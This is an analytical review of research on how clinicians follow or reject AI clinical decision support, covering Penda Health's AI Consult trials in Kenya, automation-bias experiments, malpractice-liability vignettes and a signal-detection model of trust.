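The left-in-red rate rewards clinicians for following the model's advice, even when it is wrong. If a clinician follows a mistaken alert, the model will usually turn the response yellow or green, which improves the clinician's score. A clinician who correctly rejects the alert leaves the visit in red and drops in the rankings. The 17 refusals of unsafe advice in the trial would therefore have counted against the clinicians who made them.

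Coaching could still be worthwhile if enough of the alerts are right. If Penda had persuaded its clinicians to act on every alert they ignored in the sample, they would have acted on 206 more safe alerts and 17 more unsafe ones, a ratio of about 12 to 1. This would have done more good than harm unless an unsafe alert typically does more than 12 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The harm might be that large in some clinics, because many safe alerts only prompt clinicians to record more detail, while one unsafe alert can put a patient on the wrong drug.

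The earlier study's results for the alerts were less favourable. Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour for each part of the record with the physicians' ratings.

| | Errors when left in red | Errors when left in yellow | Errors when left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

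Red treatments contained errors twice as often as green ones, so the red alerts were informative. But the physicians found no error in about a third of the treatments left in red, and coaching clinicians to change those plans would have gained little. A third of the treatments marked green contained an error, and a clinician who learns to trust the colours completely will stop looking for those errors.

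For tests, the colours were not clearly related to the physicians' ratings. On this evidence, there was little reason to press clinicians to clear red alerts about tests. Few visits had tests left in red, though, so a weak relation may exist.

The alerts could also become less accurate if the ministry revised a guideline, a supplier ran out of a drug, or Penda introduced the tool in a clinic with fewer tests. The left-in-red rate would stay low, because well-coached clinicians would go on clearing the alerts. They might even learn to make the tool's mistakes, just as they learned to avoid the errors it caught. Penda sensibly reviewed its red alerts before the coaching began, but it would need to repeat the review whenever the model, the guidelines or the supplies changed.

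The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it is a better guide to ordinary use. It cannot show how coaching affects how often clinicians follow unsafe alerts in particular, and the earlier study did not measure how often they did so.

### What neither study tested

Neither study can show how much the local adaptation contributed, because both compared an adapted tool with no tool. A test of localisation would need another group of clinicians using the same tool without the Kenyan instructions. Comparing AI Consult 2 with its predecessor would not isolate the effect of localisation either, because Penda also changed the timing and length of the advice and how strongly managers encouraged clinicians to use it.

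The adaptation did not remove every local conflict. At the end of the first study, 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered a survey, and all 36 said it improved their care. Some still asked Penda to include locally available drugs. One had had trouble with the tool's advice on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure, and wanted it updated with Kenyan guidelines. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how many of the 42 unsafe alerts in the trial conflicted with local guidelines or supplies.

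As Penda revised the advice, the share of clinicians' ratings that were thumbs down fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% in later weeks. Better local fit may account for some of this fall, but Penda was also making the tool faster and more reliable in the same month.

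## Experiments with wrong or non-standard advice

When a Penda clinician and the AI arrived at the same bad prescription, reviewers often could not tell whether the AI had caused it. An experiment can measure the AI's effect because the researcher knows the right answer to each case and can compare clinicians who saw the AI's advice with others who did not. If the patients are simulated, wrong advice also harms nobody. But participants know they are in a study and have no queue of patients waiting, so they may behave differently at work.

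### Wrong advice that some physicians could not see

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) asked 13 family doctors from Madrid to hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor saw these suggestions in real time in 140 consultations, while the software hid them in the other 120. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong suggestions were the assistant's own mistakes.

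Three other family doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing who had seen the AI's suggestions. The table compares each doctor's first diagnosis with the AI's main suggestion.

| | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI right: doctor gave the same right diagnosis | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

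Doctors who saw the AI's wrong suggestion gave the same diagnosis 57% of the time, but this overstates how often they followed the advice, because doctors who could not see the suggestion gave that diagnosis 40% of the time. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened without the AI's advice, which would account for only about eight.

After adjustment for the doctor and the case, wrong suggestions raised agreement by an estimated 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). The AI could account for anywhere from none to about two-thirds of the matches.

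A doctor and an AI can plausibly make the same mistake independently. The researchers chose cases in which doctors are prone to miss the diagnosis, and the features that mislead a doctor can also mislead a model. The assistant also worked only from what was said, so if the doctor never asked about a symptom, it was missing from the assistant's information too.

The 57% is close to the 58% follow rate for harmful advice in Penda's record review, but the two studies measured different things, so the Spanish comparison cannot be used to correct the Kenyan figure. It does show that a follow rate that size can consist mostly of errors clinicians would have made without the AI.

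The table also suggests that the doctors gave good and bad suggestions about the same extra weight. Showing the suggestion raised agreement by 18 points when the AI was right and by 16 points when it was wrong. The doctors still benefited overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. The share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 65% to 75%.

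Wrong suggestions may also have led doctors away from correct diagnoses. The doctor's first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations with visible suggestions and 61 with hidden ones. Subtracting the cases where both the doctor and the AI were right leaves 6 correct diagnoses in the 51 consultations where doctors saw a wrong suggestion, and 14 in the 47 where it was hidden. This assumes that the judges recorded a match whenever both were right, which anyone can check in the published data.

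Visible suggestions seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter, where it fell by 8. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat this as a hypothesis. They called a case hard if doctors without the AI had got it wrong, but some of those doctors will have been unlucky, and the next doctor to see the case would have done better with or without help.

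The doctors could not consult guidelines, colleagues or the internet, which probably made the AI look more useful than it would in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The Spanish results call into question how other researchers have counted over-reliance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in which trainees read breast images, classed an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, although some trainees would presumably have given the same answer without the AI.

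*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoided this problem by having the same people read each scan with and without AI. In this small study, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. The researchers counted how often readers still rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on it.

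| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false alarms strongly influenced the inexperienced readers, who suspected 23 of the 30 scans with the AI, though they had already suspected 11 without it. The very experienced readers did not change their ratings, but each experience level had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn person could have made a large difference.

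### Wrong advice compared with right advice

Some of the best-known experiments compare wrong advice with right advice and have no group without advice. This makes the damage look larger.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output critically. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations, and could also use conventional references. Half received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

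Physicians who received error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did not lower accuracy in the other three cases, the gap was about 29 points where the advice was wrong, rather than the overall gap of about 14.

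Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but their design cannot separate the effect of that bias from the effect of losing good advice. In a hypothetical example, physicians working alone are right 70% of the time, and correct advice raises this to 90%. Physicians who ignored every piece of wrong advice would still be right only 70% of the time in those cases, 20 points below the comparison group, even though they had no automation bias. The trial therefore shows that flawed advice is much worse than good advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice.

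An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

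| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are so large that the loss of good advice is unlikely to explain them fully. If it did, inexperienced radiologists would have to be right only about a fifth of the time unaided. However, the run of ten correct suggestions may have made participants unusually trusting, and most hospitals would soon stop using a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Experience protected participants less here than in the aneurysm study, so hospitals should not rely on senior staff to catch the software's mistakes.

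*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) included all three conditions: no advice, correct advice and incorrect advice. It studied prescribing, which is closer to the use of formularies and guidelines than reading scans is. Each of 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants in 17 scenarios. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as 1 (best choice), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), and a clinician's choice received the drug's score.

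| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Incorrect | 0.299 |

Incorrect advice lowered the score by 0.058, and correct advice raised it by 0.027, an increase that chance could explain. This suggests that incorrect advice did some harm and correct advice did not help much. The results do not establish the idea from Penda's record review that bad advice influences clinicians more than good advice does, because the published confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could easily produce the difference between the two effects.

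In this experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Even though a third of the recommendations were wrong, scores fell slightly as familiarity rose, while confidence went up. Sceptical clinicians who reject most advice have to rely on their own judgement, which may be no better.

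### When the wrong answer is the cautious one

An antibiotic experiment found more resistance to wrong advice. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that advises when a hospital patient can switch from an antibiotic drip to tablets. Switching early spares the patient time on a drip and saves the hospital money, but doctors often wait longer than necessary. In the experiment, 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals each judged 12 written cases, some with the AI's advice and some without, for a total of 504 decisions.

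In many of the cases, clinicians made similar choices with and without the AI, and they identified and ignored its incorrect advice. Where the advice changed their choices, it made them less willing to switch patients from a drip to tablets. The odds of switching with the AI were about an eighth of the odds without it (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). In the case with the clearest change, most clinicians without the AI chose tablets, but most who saw its advice kept the drip.

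CAMO-Net's own summary, *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, says that the result challenges concerns about over-reliance, but this overstates what such a small study can show. If half of the clinicians saw the advice for any given case, each group had about 21 people. A comparison that small can reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. The effect of wrong advice in the Spanish study was about 17 points, and this study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

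The participants were also well placed to catch errors. A third specialised in infectious diseases, many were recruited through the British Infection Association's mailing list, and all had a national decision aid on switching, whether or not they saw the AI. Wrong advice is easier to reject for a clinician who can look up the guideline and only has to answer yes or no than for one who must read several paragraphs about an undiagnosed patient. If the guideline is what protected these clinicians, it would protect them only from advice that conflicts with it.

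Wrong advice is also harder to define in this experiment. Bolton and colleagues observe that infectious-disease decisions often have no agreed right answer. In the case with the clearest change, the advice to keep the patient on the drip matched what the hospital had done, but the hospital could have been too cautious.

The shift towards keeping the drip suggests that clinicians weigh the direction of advice as well as its quality. In interviews, participants described a culture of caution about antibiotics, which fits with advice to wait. A doctor who wrongly keeps a patient on a drip for another day is unlikely to see any immediate harm, but would easily notice a relapse after an early switch. Clinicians may therefore be more likely to accept wrong advice when it errs on the side they already favour. The same could happen when AI advice conflicts with local guidelines, because a broader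 antibiotic than the guideline allows may seem safer.

### Picking from a long list of suggestions

Most experiments score advice as a single answer that the clinician accepts or rejects. In practice, a language model often produces a list of tests, drugs and referrals, and the clinician picks from it. The study by Bergamaschi and colleagues examined this process across 200 cases. In one, a physician rejected premature thyroid treatment but accepted the suggested test.

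Nine primary care physicians each submitted a written plan, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise the plan. Writing the plan down first avoids much of the uncertainty that affected Penda's records. A language model graded the initial and final plans against a clinical reference work, without being told which came first.

The share of plans that fully met the reference rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The revised plan earned a better grade in 51 cases and a worse one in six. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases and dropped a necessary test in 3.5%. They left their plan unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones, which is sensible if they recognized that they knew less about the specialist cases.

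Bergamaschi and colleagues say that physicians often filtered the recommendations selectively. They point out that real doctors must ration tests, referrals and time, while a model can list every textbook step without facing those limits. The experiment imposed no such limits, so it cannot show how physicians filter advice under those pressures. Physicians changed their plans in about 168 of the 200 cases, and they would probably have accepted fewer additions in a busy clinic with few tests.

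The grading also favours long plans. A physician loses marks for leaving out a low-value test, even though the omission may not harm the patient. The reference was the US edition, so a higher grade means a plan closer to American practice, which is not necessarily an improvement in a clinic with a different guideline. No comparison group revised its plans without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from reviewing the plans a second time. The researchers do not report how often physicians accepted wrong recommendations, so the rate at which they followed harmful advice cannot be calculated.

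### Blame for following or rejecting the AI

Clinicians may also consider who will be blamed if the patient comes to harm. Legal scholars have argued that malpractice law discourages doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care, because courts tend to protect doctors who do what other doctors do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this argument on 2,000 US adults. Each read one of four versions of a story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. The patient came to harm in every version.

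In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case, while US courts commonly leave the decision to a jury. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

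| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Non-standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a slip on a seven-point scale.)

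When a doctor departed from the guideline, US adults rated the non-standard dose 0.4 points higher if the AI had recommended it, and German physicians rated it 0.8 points higher. The AI's recommendation made almost no difference to German adults' ratings.

When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, none of the three groups showed a clear preference for whether the doctor should accept or reject it. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the ratings for accepting and rejecting as equivalent, but their definition of equivalent allows a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points. That is about as large as the drop in ratings among US adults and German physicians when the doctor rejected standard advice. The estimates for the two large groups of laypeople are precise enough that any difference is probably small. For the physicians, the data are compatible with anything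 from a slight preference for rejecting the non-standard advice to a substantial preference for accepting it.

The researchers conclude that all three groups gave credit both for following the AI and for giving standard care. But the German physicians' ratings fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that they gave credit only for following the AI. They rated accepting the AI's advice almost the same whether the dose was standard or not, and the statistical test showed no clear combined effect. The sample of 248 physicians is too small to tell which explanation is right.

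The results are reassuring for a clinician who follows non-standard advice only about the chance of blame once harm has occurred. The chance of being held liable is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of blame if harm occurs. Suppose a court would blame the doctor in 30% of harmful cases, whichever dose the doctor gave. If the standard dose harms 2% of patients and the non-standard dose harms 4%, choosing the non-standard dose raises the doctor's risk of liability from 0.6% to 1.2%. A clinician therefore still has to judge whether the AI's departure from the guideline is good for the patient, and would be wise to record why.

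Fear of blame could also push clinicians to accept harmful advice that matches local guidelines. US adults and German physicians judged doctors most harshly for rejecting advice that matched standard care, and most of the harmful advice at Penda matched the local guidelines. A clinician who rightly rejects such advice could therefore face the harshest judgement if the patient does badly for some other reason.

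These results come from a single ovarian cancer scenario in which the hospital used the AI tool routinely. People may judge a doctor differently for consulting a chatbot privately. In a 2026 experiment described by Penn State, the way a hospital built AI into a doctor's work also affected how much blame mock jurors assigned. No version of the ovarian cancer scenario involved two competing standards, such as an American dose and a Kenyan one. If the AI recommended the American dose, it is unclear which dose a court in Nairobi would treat as standard.

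### Separating local conflict from harm

None of these experiments varies conflict with local guidance separately from harmfulness, although another vignette study may have done so. Jacobs and colleagues varied whether the recommended drug was good or bad, but their example of a bad drug also went against published guidelines: venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure. A clinician who rejected it might have recognised the danger or simply known the guideline. Tobia and colleagues varied whether the advice was standard, but the patient was harmed in every case. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* gave intensive-care doctors safe and unsafe dose recommendations for simulated sepsis patients, and *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* tracked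 trust across 21 cases with right and wrong advice. Both varied the quality of the advice but not whether it agreed with a formulary.

A suitable experiment would keep the AI's advice identical and independently vary whether it is unsafe for the patient and whether it conflicts with the formulary. Suppose the AI recommends ibuprofen for a patient with knee pain. The patient would have healthy kidneys in half of the versions and failing kidneys, which ibuprofen can damage further, in the other half. Within each half, the clinic's formulary would allow ibuprofen freely in half of the versions and require a senior colleague's approval in the rest. Requiring approval works better than leaving the drug off the formulary, which would make the advice impossible to follow.

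For each of the four versions, half of the clinicians should see the advice and half should not. The difference between the two groups' choices is the effect of the advice.

| Formulary and patient | Chose ibuprofen, advice shown | Chose ibuprofen, advice hidden | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, healthy kidneys | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Unrestricted, failing kidneys | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
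| Restricted, healthy kidneys | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| Restricted, failing kidneys | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

The clinicians discounted advice that conflicted with the formulary, but they did not seem to recognise when advice was harmful. The advice pushed them towards ibuprofen just as strongly whether it was safe or dangerous. If they had recognised the harm, it would have had little or no effect for patients with failing kidneys under either formulary. They followed harmful advice far less often than safe advice because they already knew to be careful with failing kidneys, so the "advice shown" column alone makes them look better at spotting harmful advice than they were. Discounting advice that conflicted with the formulary spared some patients with failing kidneys from ibuprofen, but it also deprived some patients with healthy kidneys of a useful drug.

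The researchers would need many drugs and illnesses, since clinicians might know ibuprofen's risks unusually well. They should also attribute each recommendation to a different AI system, as Jacobs and colleagues did, so that one bad recommendation does not affect how clinicians respond to the next.

The experiment would need about 280 decisions in each of its eight groups, or roughly 2,200 in all, to detect a 15-point difference between the effects of harmful advice that fits the formulary and harmful advice that conflicts with it. This would take nearly 190 clinicians judging 12 cases each, and somewhat more if each clinician's answers tend to resemble one another. An online study could easily recruit that many, since Jacobs and colleagues recruited their 220 clinicians in two days for a $20 gift card each.

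## Does losing trust change which advice is followed?

A clinician who sees an AI tool recommend an unavailable drug in the morning may treat its advice differently for the rest of the day. Most experiments with wrong advice examined each decision on its own, so they could not detect such a change. Agweyu and colleagues believe that clinicians at Penda lost confidence in AI Consult 1 and then ignored good advice. A simple model helps to show how a loss of trust could and could not change the two follow rates.

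### A threshold for accepting advice

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. When a clinician decides whether to follow a recommendation, the evidence is their impression of its quality, represented in the model as a number. In the model, the clinician follows the recommendation if that number exceeds a threshold, *c*. Helpful advice usually makes a better impression than harmful advice, but some harmful advice looks more convincing than some helpful advice.

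The model assumes that the impressions from each kind of advice form a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for helpful advice has its centre at *d*/2, and the curve for harmful advice has its centre at −*d*/2. The follow rates are then:

- Helpful advice: Φ(*d*/2 − *c*)
- Harmful advice: Φ(−*d*/2 − *c*)

The distance between the two centres, *d*, measures how well the clinician can tell helpful advice from harmful advice. At *d* = 0, the clinician follows both equally often. The threshold *c* measures scepticism. At *c* = 0, the threshold lies halfway between the two centres, and at higher values advice has to look better before the clinician follows it. Φ(*z*), where Φ is phi, is the percentage of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(0.5) is 69% and Φ(−0.5) is 31%.

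A clinician with *d* = 1 and *c* = 0 follows 69% of helpful advice and 31% of harmful advice. If several bad recommendations make the clinician more sceptical of everything the tool produces, and *c* rises to 0.5, those rates fall to 50% and 16%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 80 are harmful, roughly the share that reviewers found at Penda.

| | Before (*c* = 0) | After (*c* = 0.5) | Change |
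|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice followed (of 920) | 636 | 460 | −176 |
| Harmful advice followed (of 80) | 25 | 13 | −12 |

For each piece of harmful advice the clinician avoids, they also stop following about 15 pieces of helpful advice. That is worthwhile only if following harmful advice typically does more than 15 times as much damage as following helpful advice does good. The clinician is no better at telling harmful advice from helpful advice. The rates alone make the change look better than it is, because the rate of following harmful advice fell by about half, while the rate of following helpful advice fell by just over a quarter.

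The best threshold, *c*, depends on the stakes. If following harmful advice does *h* times as much damage as following helpful advice does good, the best *c* in this example is ln(*h* × 80/920)/*d*, where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal stakes (*h* = 1), this gives −2.4, so the clinician should follow almost all the advice. A threshold of 0.5 is best only when *h* is about 19.

These numbers include advice that the clinician already agreed with. Advice that contradicts the clinician is wrong more often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten experimental datasets, four of them medical. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, but in only about 62% of disagreements. It correctly contradicted people in 21% of all cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%.

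People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. If one person had produced these averages, their *d* would be about 0.43 and their threshold, *c*, about 0.63. Raising that threshold by another 0.5 would prevent about 33 good changes of mind and about 14 bad ones per 1,000 cases. Distrust would still reduce accuracy, but it would prevent a little over two good changes for each bad one, instead of 15.

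### What the Kenyan rates imply

*d* and *c* can be calculated from a pair of follow rates. If *z*(*p*) is the number for which Φ gives the percentage *p*, then *d* = *z*(helpful rate) − *z*(harmful rate) and *c* = −½[*z*(helpful rate) + *z*(harmful rate)]. Agweyu and colleagues reported a helpful rate of 22% and a harmful rate of 58%. Their *z* values are −0.77 and 0.20, so *d* is about −0.97 and *c* is about 0.29.

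A negative *d* means that the clinicians found harmful advice more convincing than helpful advice. A general loss of trust cannot cause this, because it raises *c* without changing *d*. It lowers both follow rates, but the higher one stays higher. If the same clinicians had been more trusting, with *c* at 0, their follow rates under the model would have been 31% for helpful advice and 69% for harmful advice, both higher than their actual rates.

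This conclusion holds even if the two bell curves have different widths. Clinicians followed more than half of the harmful advice, so the average piece of harmful advice must have cleared their threshold. If helpful advice had looked better on average, they would have followed more than half of that too, but they followed 22%.

The negative *d* therefore needs another explanation. Part of it may come from how reviewers counted, because they could record a clinician as following harmful advice when the advice only endorsed a plan already in the notes. If only full adoption counts, the rates are 14% for helpful advice and 22% for harmful advice, and *d* shrinks to −0.30.

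The result may also depend on which cases are counted. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that dermatologists followed correct AI advice substantially more often than incorrect advice. The pattern reverses if we count only the cases in which the dermatologist's first answer differed from the AI's. In those cases, dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases where it was correct (10.0%) and gave up their own correct answer in 82 of 569 cases where the AI was wrong (14.4%), a difference of *d* = −0.22.

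A dermatologist who disagrees with correct advice has already found a wrong answer convincing, so they are unusually resistant to the advice. The 22% from Penda is biased in the same way because it covers only visits where the clinician had already written something risky.

A loss of trust could in principle reverse the order of the two rates if clinicians began to judge all advice by how well it fitted local practice, and helpful advice fitted less well than harmful advice. It would then lower *d* as well as raise *c*. But reviewers found at most 21 answers that did not fit local guidelines or the patient's circumstances. Even if all 21 contained helpful advice that clinicians rejected for this reason, they would account for only about 4% of the 480 visits in which clinicians could have used the AI's advice to make a risky plan safer. Unrecorded drug shortages would raise that figure, but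 it would have to be many times higher to explain the Kenyan rates.

### Other ways to respond to bad advice

A clinician who receives bad advice might distrust only the drug names, check all advice more closely, open the tool less often, or carry on as before. The next table shows the model's results for each response, starting from *d* = 1 and *c* = 0. It assumes that closer checking raises *d* to 1.5, that 100 of the 1,000 pieces of advice name a drug, and that eight of those 100 are harmful. Distrusting drug names raises *c* to 0.5 for those 100 only.

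| Response | Helpful advice followed | Harmful advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 636 of 920 (69%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| General distrust | 460 of 920 (50%) | 13 of 80 (16%) |
| Distrust of drug names only | 619 of 920 (67%) | 23 of 80 (29%) |
| Closer checking | 712 of 920 (77%) | 18 of 80 (23%) |
| Asking half as often | 318 of 460 (69%) | 12 of 40 (31%) |

Only closer checking improves both follow rates. Asking the AI half as often avoids about as much harmful advice as general distrust does, but loses nearly twice as much helpful advice. A researcher who looked only at follow rates would miss this effect, because asking less often changes neither rate.

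Distrust of drug names has little effect either way. This response also best fits the interviews at Penda, where clinicians complained about unavailable medicines while their confidence in the tool grew.

Some of those clinicians did ask selectively. Obong'o and colleagues report that six interviewees used AI Consult 1 only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. Their choices seem to have depended more on the case and their confidence in handling it than on any loss of trust. Asking only about hard cases could still increase the share of harmful answers a clinician sees, because the model is probably wrong more often on those cases. Its errors there may also be harder to spot.

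### Trust and acceptance over 21 cases

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing these possibilities. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 short fictional cases. For each case, they read a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, accepted or rejected it, and answered three questions about their trust in it. They then learned whether it had been correct. They gained points for good decisions and lost them for bad ones. The researchers had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

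Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, before they learned which were wrong. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), along with 568 of 680 correct ones (84%). They had some ability to recognise bad advice (*d* = 0.98), but they accepted advice too readily (*c* = −0.49) for a tool that was wrong more than half the time.

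Clinicians made the right decision 66% of the time. More scepticism would have raised this to only about 69%, even at the best possible threshold for accepting advice. Doubling *d*, which measures how well they distinguished good advice from bad, would have raised it to about 80% without any change in the threshold.

Each participant saw one of two series of cases, which allows a rough test of whether falling trust changes decisions. Trust fell by about 1.1 points during series A and stayed level during series B. Yet participants accepted similar shares of wrong recommendations (49% in series A and 51% in series B) and of correct ones (85% in series A and 82% in series B).

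Losing trust may have had a small effect that those figures don't show. Series B had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. If those answers are excluded, participants in series B accepted 54% of wrong recommendations and 89% of correct ones. Both rates are slightly higher than in series A, as one would expect if the loss of trust in series A had made people more sceptical of all recommendations. But the two series contained different cases, so the difference may have nothing to do with trust.

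Learning about an error did not visibly make participants better at catching later ones. The first wrong recommendation came fifth in both series, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted 346 of the 680 later wrong recommendations (51%). The researchers did not randomize the order of the cases, so the later errors may have been more convincing than the first.

Choudhury and colleagues also found that trust in one recommendation predicted trust in the next. Participants may have carried an impression from case to case, or some may have given higher scores throughout. Most participants were nurses, who do not ordinarily make all of these diagnoses, so physicians or Kenyan clinical officers might have been better at recognising the errors.

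The table compares these results with the others in this section and with the red alerts that physicians reviewed in Penda's trial of AI Consult 2.

| Evidence | Helpful advice followed | Harmful or wrong advice followed | *d* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, record review | 22% | 58% | −0.97 | 0.29 |
| Penda's trial, red alerts | 78% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.50 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 84% | 50% | 0.98 | −0.49 |
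| Berger and colleagues, disagreements only | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Küper and colleagues, disagreements only | 10% | 14% | −0.22 | 1.17 |

The researchers counted in different ways, so the rows cannot be used to rank the groups. But *d* does not exceed 1 in any row. At *d* = 1, a clinician who follows 84% of good advice will also follow about half of the bad advice.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, supports the view that trust mainly affects clinicians' threshold for accepting AI advice. Clinicians' attitudes to AI, such as trust, predicted how often they accepted its recommendations in 10 of the 11 studies that examined this. The review also found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct advice from incorrect.

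None of the 45 studies tested whether clinicians' initial attitudes affected the quality of their decisions, and only five measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. More trusting clinicians accepted more advice, but nobody knows how much of the extra advice was good. In half of the ten studies that compared experts with less expert clinicians, the experts followed AI advice less often. Following less advice would protect experts from some wrong advice even if they were no better at recognising it.

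### What happens after an error

Trust in an AI system falls after people see it make an error. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, asked 50 licensed US pharmacists to check whether the pills in a vial matched the prescription. An AI system helped with 200 of each pharmacist's 300 checks. After each AI-assisted check, the pharmacist learned whether the AI had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The ratings moved by about 16 points after an error and three after a correct answer. These changes shrank as the pharmacists got used to the system.

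Kim and colleagues chose images that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to about 79%. In a real pharmacy, errors would be rarer and might surprise pharmacists more, but trust would have longer to recover between them. The researchers did not analyse whether pharmacists who lost trust then overrode the AI more often.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that only 57 explicitly measured trust. Of those, 41 relied mainly on asking people about it.

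The type of error may matter too. A false alarm warns of a problem that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to warn of a real one. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do. Kim and colleagues' table instead shows larger drops after false alarms. However, their design called for 16 false alarms for every five misses, while the table lists about ten misses for every false alarm. They may have swapped the two labels, in which case their results would agree with the earlier research.

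False alarms can also change how people respond to warnings without changing how they respond when there is no warning. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes these two responses as somewhat independent. A clinician who has seen too many unfounded red alerts from AI Consult 2 might start to ignore red but still take green as reassurance. That clinician would miss useful warnings and be no more likely to catch bad plans the tool had marked green.

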